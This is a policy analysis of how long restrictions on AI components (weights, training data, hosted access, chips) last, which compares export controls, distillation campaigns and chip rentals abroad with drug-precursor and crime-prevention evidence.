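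It is unclear whether the lag between open-weight and leading models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time to match the first leading model of each era has halved twice, from about 17 months to 8.5 and then to 4.8. But the last figure depends on starting from Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. AISI also finds that the lag in cybersecurity has narrowed, from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7. But Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, shows the average general lag rising from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1. The evidence doesn't support assuming that the lag will keep halving.

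### What the lag means for dangerous abilities

The lag gives society an adaptation buffer, which is time to prepare before a new ability becomes widely available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September its researchers had found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3.

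Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports Anthropic's account. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Open-weight models had therefore acquired the ability within five months, though GLM-5.3 still scores five points below the closed model, Mythos Preview, on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

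The buffer ends for good once somebody publishes the weights. The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can keep and share copies, run them on private computers where the developer can't see, and remove the safeguards. A developer can still keep its next model closed, as Alibaba does with its best ones. The existing copies will then fall behind the leaders, but they can still do everything they could before.

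Using a copy still costs money, though often less than using the closed model it matches. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released up to a year earlier, so a user may be able to match a frontier model without a data centre within about a year of its release.

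### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Training text is as easy to copy as weights, and most developers start with much the same public web pages. Owners of private data, such as records of how customers use a product, can keep it to themselves. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of its training data. Unlike the other restrictions on weights, this one applies to every copy of the model.

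O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering a model's training data prevents people from teaching it dangerous knowledge later. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

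O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model, trained without the dangerous information, can still use it if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models, which may be able to infer more of the missing information.

Later results are mixed. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Boyi Wei's team tested the model in late 2025 and concluded that this gave less protection than hoped, because people could quickly recover some of the missing knowledge. In December 2025 Igor Shilov's team tried confining unwanted knowledge to one part of a small model during training and then deleting that part. The model needed seven times as many training steps to relearn the material as a model treated with a standard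 removal method after training.

Leaving dangerous material out of training data probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can identify documents about dangerous viruses and train a model without them. Attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Omission also works only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, since users can otherwise choose a model trained on the dangerous material.

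### Barred users and copied answers

Hosted access is the easiest component to withdraw, because the provider can close an account at any time, but keeping the user out is harder. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used them anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

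The companies bought access from resellers who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Operators of booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, returned about as fast after police seized their sites, though they had to rebuild first.

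The developers wanted Claude's answers as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models. In an early example, from March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600 in total. The resulting model imitated the OpenAI model well in simple conversations but contained much less knowledge.

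The alleged campaigns are far larger. In February Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had accused seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. The increase may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

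In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint warning about distillation by Chinese developers. They accuse six companies of running distillation campaigns and say the companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A ban may therefore barely delay the user.

Developers can avoid the provider altogether by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct access. The provider sees only an ordinary customer, and the record being sold is a file that anyone can copy.

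It is much less certain how much the copied answers helped. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say that DeepSeek used it to train R1. DeepSeek told *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic has a stake in the question because it supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

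The size of the campaigns gives a rough idea of what they could achieve. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Anthropic first attributed less than a fifth of that number of exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, but 16 times that number to MiniMax. If each exchange is about as useful as one of those examples, MiniMax had plenty of data and DeepSeek would have needed other sources.

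Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, doesn't produce an equal model even with enough data. In DeepSeek's own tests, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 73% on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well in varied situations.

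Timing also limits how much copying can explain. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If a training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have started before Fable 5.1 was public and could have used that model's answers only in the last stages of training. Answers from earlier models could have helped throughout.

### Renting chips abroad

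Computing hardware is the only component of an AI system that nobody can copy. Governments can restrict its sale, and barred buyers then have to smuggle chips or make their own. For most of the period since 2022, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, because US export rules controlled where an advanced chip went but mostly not who used it over the internet.

Code and data are easy to move to the rented machines. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet would have taken months. They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there to train a model. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The practice had grown since the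 US blocked Nvidia's H20 chip that April, so companies took at most seven months to start renting chips on a noticeable scale.

Renting can give a company something permanent. Once training is finished, it can copy the weights home and stop paying. Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations are a useful example, wherever Moonshot actually trained it. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the final training run would need

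5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.45 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4 million chip-hours.

A training run of about 4 million chip-hours takes 17 days on 10,000 rented chips. It costs about $8 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the earlier experiments, which usually need more computing power than the final run. Regulators who discovered the rental after a month could end it, but they couldn't take back the trained model.

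A company that serves millions of customers needs chips for as long as the service runs. A ban on renting chips would interrupt the service immediately, unless the company had enough chips of its own.

Renting also makes national shares of computing power misleading. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those figures are based on where the chips are, so a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. China's 10% therefore understates the computing power its companies can use.

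The US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It is too recent for anyone to have measured how long adversaries take to get around it. Providers will have to find out who their customers really are, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult. But a large training run is easier to notice than a chat account, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

The table compares the components. The times for weights include both the leak of the original and the wait for an open-weight equivalent.

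| Component | Cost of copying | Observed time to replacement | What still has to be bought after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Almost nothing if published, otherwise months of experiments | 4.3–8.5 months for reasoning models; 7 months for most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy | Computing power for experiments and training |
| Code libraries | Almost nothing | None for the main public libraries | Chips and skilled staff |
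| Data | Almost nothing for public text | Not measured; omitted material stayed out in one large test but partly came back in another | Private data and computing power for training |
| Weights | A few hours' download | 7 days for the LLaMA leak; 2–10 months for an open-weight equivalent | Chips to run the model, owned or rented |
| Hosted access | Nobody can copy the service, but answers are cheap to collect | From almost immediately to 24 hours | New accounts for continued use; a training run to make use of copied answers |
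| Computing hardware | Nobody can copy it | 1–2 years for large-scale smuggling; more than 4 years for home production, still incomplete; at most 7 months for a visible shift to renting | All of it, chip by chip or hour by hour |

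## Are component-level AI restrictions bound to be short-lived?

The expectation that AI controls will fail quickly rests on four premises:

1. Adversaries always evade component controls in the end.
2. They evade them faster where substitutes are cheap.
3. Information is the cheapest thing to substitute.
4. The parts of AI that governments can restrict are mostly information.

All four are at least partly true. Together they make a good case against relying for long on secret methods or locked-up model weights, but a much weaker case against chip controls.

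### Do adversaries always get through?

Adversaries have found ways around nearly every control with a documented history. Giommoni and colleagues conclude that for drug precursors "no intervention is permanent", and the global methamphetamine trade fits that conclusion. According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while authorities reported intercepting 85% less of its precursors and dismantling 94% fewer laboratories. UNODC attributes the contrast to larger production sites, production moving to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory.

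But "in the end" sets no deadline, so no control can disprove the premise. Researchers saw almost no recovery in the eight years after the 2006 permanganate rule, but that doesn't rule out a later one. Under the premise, any evasion also counts as failure. Russian importers got around the chip controls within months, yet in 2023 they may still have been getting far fewer chips than before.

How much partial evasion matters depends on the component. One leaked file of weights is enough to defeat an attempt to keep them secret, but one smuggled server is not enough to defeat a restriction on chips. The first premise is therefore a serious objection to relying on secret weights and a mild one to restricting chips.

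### Do cheap substitutes speed up evasion?

The table ranks the main cases by workaround time, quickest first. It omits the fentanyl shortage because nobody has shown that a control caused it.

| Case | What evaders needed | Workaround time | Recovery time | Residual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2022 | Nothing, as the code kept running | Zero | Not reached in the 31 months of sanctions | Use down about 72% |
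| EU listing of APAAN, 2013 | A chemical already on sale | Zero | About 5 years, judging by seizures | Probably small |
| Booter seizures, 2022 | New web addresses | 19 hours | 6 weeks | Little or none |
| Ban on Claude in China | New accounts | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Resellers' fees |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | One leaked file | 7 days | 7 days | Chips to run the model |
| Battlefield goods for Russia, 2022 | New middlemen | Probably 1–2 months | 5–10 months by value | Prices up 60–120% |
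| US limits on Nvidia chips, 2023 | A new design, the H20 | 3.5 months | Not reached in 18 months | 85% less computing power per chip |
| Closure of a methamphetamine supplier, 1995 | Other suppliers | At most 4 months | 4 months for price, 18 for use | Little or none |
| OpenAI's secret reasoning method, 2024 | Experiments and a training run | 4 months | 8.5 months | Computing power for training |
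| AI chips smuggled to China | Middlemen and insiders | At most 15 months | Unknown | Resale at 1.5–2 times the maker's price |
| Google services for Huawei, 2019 | A rival phone platform | 25 months | Not reached after 65 months | Far fewer apps |
| Chipmaking technology for Huawei, 2019 | Factories and know-how | About 4 years | Not reached | AI chip output under a fifth of the lost supply |
| Sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Unknown | No evasion seen | Little or none in 5–8 years | Cocaine price up 100%, disputed |

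These cases support the second premise for workaround time. In the five quickest, evaders needed at most a new address or account, a chemical already on the market, or one leaked file, but they took years when they had to build a phone platform or a chip industry.

Having a cheap substitute seems to predict when the first evader gets through better than it predicts when the market recovers. Tornado Cash users needed no substitute, yet most of them stayed away. Amphetamine suppliers had a replacement for APAAN ready in advance, but recovery still took about five years.

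The test is also somewhat circular, since people tend to judge how cheap a substitute was after seeing how fast it spread. Giommoni and colleagues attribute methamphetamine's quick rebounds to its producers' flexibility, which is plausible, but nobody measured that flexibility beforehand.

Selective reporting probably exaggerates the difference in workaround times between information and physical goods. A leak on a public forum has an exact date, but smugglers hide their first success, so researchers tend to date it too late. The table also omits secrets that were never leaked. It includes LLaMA because someone leaked it, but a closed model whose weights have never leaked has no workaround time to record.

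In drug research, the worry is instead that successes are over-reported, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Giommoni counts twelve such studies from James Cunningham's team alone. But researchers also publish failures. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that Czech rules did not reduce arrests or non-fatal poisonings, and Giommoni and colleagues classed most of the interventions they reviewed as ineffective.

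They were also fairly strict about what counted as a success. They did not count a 1992 US rule on solvents as effective, even though cocaine seizures fell 29% afterward, because price and purity did not change. With three independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect about 14% of the time.

### How hard is it to get the first copy?

The third premise is clearly true once a copy of a model is out of its developer's control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a developer who deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other governments that no copies remained. Barnett rates the release of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing chips "difficult".

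The time until the first leak depends heavily on the number of developers. Suppose each developer with an equally capable model has a 2% chance every month of leaking or publishing it. With one developer, the model stays secret for 50 months on average. With five acting independently, the first copy gets out after about 10 months, however careful the other four are. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

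If nothing leaks, adversaries have to rebuild, which costs far more than copying. Imitation also gives them less of an advantage than one might expect because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading labs read their rivals' papers and hire their researchers too. If both sides benefit equally from a new method, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

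According to Cloutier and colleagues, the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Secrecy therefore delays the others repeatedly, but only while the leaders keep finding new approaches to hide.

### Which parts of AI are not information?

Four of the six components of an AI system are information, and the other two are hosted access and chips. This count is a weak guide to how long restrictions will last, because developers who have copied everything else can still be stuck without chips.

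The number of chips an adversary needs depends on what it wants to do. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. A limit on chips can therefore hold back a company that wants to train a leading model or serve millions of customers, but it does very little against a small group with a downloaded model. Toner calls export controls "useless" for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but considers them much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest clusters.

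Chips are also easier to track at the source than most goods in the table, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need. Smuggling may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power, but the controls have still left a large gap. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee. One site can't represent a whole country, but the estimate is consistent with Huawei's small share of world chip output.

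Hosted access is a weaker exception, because barred users return so quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. This is nearly right for people who only want to use an existing open-weight model, but advanced chips are a real bottleneck for anyone who wants to train the next frontier model, though restrictions on them can sometimes be evaded.

### How much delay does a higher price buy?

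Chip controls make computing power dearer, and a simple formula converts the extra cost into time. Suppose a certain capability costs C to reach today, and that this cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is C/rᵗ. A control that multiplies the cost by k raises it to kC/rᵗ. An adversary with a budget of B can afford the capability once kC/rᵗ = B, which gives

t = ln(kC/B) / ln r.

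Without the control, k is 1. Subtracting that case leaves

delay = ln k / ln r years.

The control delays rich and poor adversaries equally if neither could afford the capability at the start, because the length of the delay doesn't depend on the starting cost or the adversary's budget.

Smuggled AI chips resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 3-fold each year, as a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 suggested, a 2-fold markup delays a buyer with a fixed budget by 7.6 months, and a 1.5-fold markup by 4.4 months. Most newer estimates of that rate are higher, which would make the delays shorter.

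*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and found that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about 6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the most efficient model to reach each level. It calculated falls of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and its overall guess was 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviewed these and other studies and estimated about 10-fold.

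The low-end estimate, about 2.5-fold, comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pools four estimates and gives most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them.

| Estimate | r | Delay from a 2-fold markup | Delay from a 1.5-fold markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 9.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 2024 study | 3 | 7.6 months | 4.4 months |
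| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4.6 months | 2.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| MIRI | 20 | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |

Epoch AI's figure is probably the best for this purpose, because it concerns training and accounts for the later training stages that have driven much recent progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range, 2-fold to 6-fold, but takes it from a 2024 study. Still, Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so a 2-fold markup could cause a delay of anywhere from two months to a year. Anson Ho, who made the estimate, admits that it might change from day to day.

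One real case suggests that progress may be faster than 10-fold a year for a rival who can learn from the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, using an estimated eleventh of the computing power. At 10-fold a year, that saving should have taken 12.5 months, so achieving it in six implies a rate of about 120-fold a year. But comparing a single pair of models can be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing power, which, taken literally, implies progress of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

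### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the adversary's budget stays fixed. If the budget grows s-fold a year, the delay shrinks to ln k / ln(rs). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. An adversary whose computing budget grew at that pace would overcome a 2-fold markup in 2.1 months instead of 3.6.

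Falling chip prices have a similar effect. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so when costs are measured in dollars, an r of 10 becomes about 15 and the delay falls to 3.1 months. But chips are only part of a project's cost. If they make up half of it, doubling their price raises the total by only 50%.

A markup also doesn't account for outright scarcity. If a company can get at most a tenth of the chips it wants at any price, k is effectively 10, and with an r of 10 the delay is a year. The controls on China aim for something closer to this than to a markup. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, although some of that gap would exist without export controls because Anthropic has more money.

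Small developers may also benefit less from progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. For very small runs, it suggests the gain over ten years could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, progress would take more than two years to offset a 2-fold markup. But those runs used hundreds of millions of times less computing power than Kimi K2.5, so the finding is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

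The value of r may also change over time. If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, costs could fall faster, which would shorten every delay. In Tadepalli's simulations, software progress became self-accelerating in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability.

The formula also covers only adversaries who train their own model. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the training cost, and any price increase for running the model doesn't last either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

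### The dispute over nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. In Toner's summary of this line of thinking, AI could soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or create new biological weapons, some people will certainly try, existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill millions.

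Toner accepts all of that but thinks indefinite denial is the wrong goal. She argues that a government can keep restricting the frontier by watching a few large buyers, because frontier models need ever bigger clusters. But the hardware needed for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, keeps getting cheaper, so restricting that capability means watching ever smaller buyers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

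She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads, to strengthen defences. Governments can lengthen this buffer by slowing the spread of models a little or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If testers see an ability coming six months before any model has it, and open-weight models follow the leaders by four months, defenders get ten months.

Bernardi and colleagues make a similar but more general case. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation remains useful after a control fails because it doesn't depend on preventing anyone from getting the capability.

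Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of controls. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. They also expect enforcement to escalate from chips to open-weight models, hosted access and eventually published research. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they concede that this needs many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

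Barnett expects much the same escalation and accepts it. Restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as chips, because better methods would otherwise let people train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Barnett thinks such limits could be justified, since containing a catastrophically dangerous model after training would be harder still. The two sides largely agree that simple controls become less effective over time, but disagree about whether the danger justifies the increasingly intrusive controls that would replace them.

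Many defenders of chip controls want only to keep China's developers behind America's. Epoch AI doesn't campaign for the controls, but its analysis gives them some support. Epoch considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and doubts that imitation can make up for a 10-fold shortage. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two to three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but is much less sure about later years. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap in AI may be widening.

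Narayanan and Kapoor object little to this aim. They call chip controls a "modest intervention" and mainly dispute that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Part of the disagreement persists because governments haven't said what the controls are for. Toner told Robert Wiblin that there has been very little clarity or agreement about their goal. Good Chinese open-weight models are evidence of failure if the goal was to deny China capable AI, but not if it was to limit how many such models China can train and run.

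### When is a delay of months worth having?

If nobody prepares, a delay only postpones the harm. That can still be worthwhile when most of the harm would come early, as with pirated games. Otherwise, the delay's value depends on how fast defenders can work.

Suppose defenders start work when an ability first appears at the frontier and halve the remaining weaknesses every six months. If attackers get the ability four months later instead of at once, the total harm they can do falls by 1 − 2^(−4/6), or 37%. The reduction would be 75% if halving the weaknesses took two months, but only 11% if it took two years.

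A four-month delay is therefore valuable for fixing widely used software, because its makers can update it quickly. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders is an example, although defenders must still fix the vulnerabilities they find. The same delay would help much less with protecting a power grid that has old equipment, or with developing a universal flu vaccine, one of the long-term projects Toner suggests. Toner also warns that if several new threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

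A control's cost matters as much as the length of the delay it causes, especially if the control stays in force after it stops working. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that precursor rules were probably cost-effective at first but may have stopped being so as producers adapted. If a control prevents four months' worth of harm, and each month of enforcement costs a tenth as much as a month of that harm, the total cost of enforcement equals the benefit after 40 months.

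## What makes a control last

A control lasts longer if the people it blocks give up instead of switching to something it doesn't cover. Criminologists have the most evidence on how often each happens, because they have studied displacement in ordinary crimes for decades.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime outside the target. Crime had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measures didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of size, the measures displaced less crime on average than they prevented.

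These rates are approximate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, which is a weaker test than showing that displacement occurred. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that police action in one area was at least as likely to reduce crime nearby as to push it there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

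Component controls probably cause more displacement than these studies found. Many of the crimes studied were impulsive, whereas a drug producer or a chip buyer has a business to keep running and money to spend on alternatives.

### Locks, helmets and metal detectors

How much crime shifts to other targets also depends on what remains unprotected. West Germany required anti-theft devices, in practice steering locks, on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961. Vehicles already on the road had to have them within another year. British manufacturers agreed to fit them only to new cars, starting in 1970. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compared the results.

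| | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | All cars and faster motorcycles | New cars only |
| Vehicle thefts soon afterwards | Down 20% from 1960 to 1963 | Up 42% from 1969 to 1973 |
| Where thieves turned | Mopeds and motorcycles | Older cars without locks |

The British locks did protect the cars that had them. New cars made up 20.9% of stolen vehicles in a sample from 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

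By 1970 the number of thefts in West Germany was back at its old level, but there were far more vehicles to steal. Thefts per vehicle fell for six years and then held steady through the 1970s. Webb also corrects an earlier claim that the locks had cut West German car theft by 63%, which relied on police figures that included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards.

The two countries differed in their locks as well as in coverage. West Germany tested lock designs centrally, while London police reported that they could overcome many British locks.

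West German thieves did not always switch to another target when one became riskier to steal. In 1980 the country began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, which made people who stole motorcycles on impulse easy to spot. Motorcycle theft fell steeply, and Webb found no sign that the thieves had gone back to stealing cars. But Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) also cite a New York case in which successful action against muggings on the subway was followed by more robberies in the street.

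In Britain, a growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which suggests that the locks deterred joyriders more than professional thieves.

Terrorists are more like the adversaries that component controls face, because they have a goal and can choose another way to pursue it. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied attacks between 1968 and 1988. American airports started screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Hijackings dropped sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The detectors made hijacking much harder permanently, but some would-be hijackers switched to other methods.

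### Concentrated suppliers and close substitutes

Officials can watch a few large suppliers more easily than thousands of small ones, and a buyer who loses a large supplier has trouble replacing it. The precursor record supports this, since company closures and wholesale rules worked more often than retail limits. But the effect of losing a large supplier fades if others have spare capacity, as they did after the 1995 methamphetamine closure.

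In AI, the manufacturers of chipmaking machines best fit this description. Equipment controls have held China's best chipmaker at the seven-nanometre generation for years. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). These controls may eventually be evaded too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of governance instead.

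A control also lasts longer if it covers close substitutes from the start. Blocking many film piracy sites at once worked where blocking one had not, and West Germany's locks left thieves no unprotected cars to switch to. By contrast, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 but waited 49 months before restricting Chinese companies' use of the same chips in foreign data centres.

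Congress is considering a broader package of bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would also address remote use. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. Together they would cover most of the ways China gets computing power, though Washington could still license sales of the older H200.

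### Help from the source country

Controls benefit from the help of the government where a product is made, which can inspect the factory and punish the exporter when a foreign government can't. China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-related substances shows the value and limits of this help. Detections of these drugs in Canada fell at first but later passed their old level. Without cooperation, another country's laws can undermine a control. Australian rules let Eric Young put strong encryption on the internet while American companies could not export theirs.

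For smuggled chips, help from transit countries matters just as much. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap isn't proof of smuggling, because countries often classify the same trade differently, but it is large for a classification difference. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting advanced American AI chips since July 2025.

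The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules with American ones. Earlier drafts banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have already weakened the ban to a requirement for American permission. Allies bear much of the cost of these controls, so the US may have to accept weaker ones to win their help.

### A clause for unlisted items

Suppliers design products to fall just outside even a broad class definition. Lawmakers can add a clause that lets officials stop an unlisted item if they have reason to think it is meant for a forbidden use. EU precursor law allows member states to do this with unlisted chemicals. Tonnes of designer precursors still reached European laboratories, because officials need evidence about each shipment, while a listing covers all of them.

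The US Commerce Department has a faster tool for chips. It can send a manufacturer a letter requiring a licence for a product that the published rules don't cover, as it did for the A100 in August 2022 and the H20 in April 2025. Such a letter takes effect almost immediately, but the H20's specifications had been circulating for 17 months before the government sent one. The delay came from deciding whether to act, and no legal clause can speed up that decision.

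### Services and customer checks

Restricting a service can have a lasting effect because the user needs the provider to keep supplying it. Huawei's loss of Google's services had such an effect. Barred users of Anthropic's Claude, however, were back within a day because, unlike Huawei, they could open new accounts under false names. The effectiveness of restricting a service is therefore limited by how well the provider knows who its customers are.

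The US rule on renting chips abroad makes such knowledge a legal duty. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that foreign data centres need a licence if they supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. This appears to be the total processing performance (TPP) score used in the chip rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

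12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

At the rate assumed earlier, the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million chip-hours, or roughly 220 days on 760 chips. A company that rented 760 chips in each of ten data centres could in principle finish in 22 days, although splitting a training run between distant sites is difficult. How well the control works will depend largely on whether officials add up what one customer rents in different places.

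Nvidia has added its own checks and now asks neoclouds, companies that buy its chips to rent them out, for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company also wants foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This test is crude, because a provider with $10 billion in revenue could still earn $4.9 billion from Chinese customers. Customer lists are more useful, but only if the names are real.

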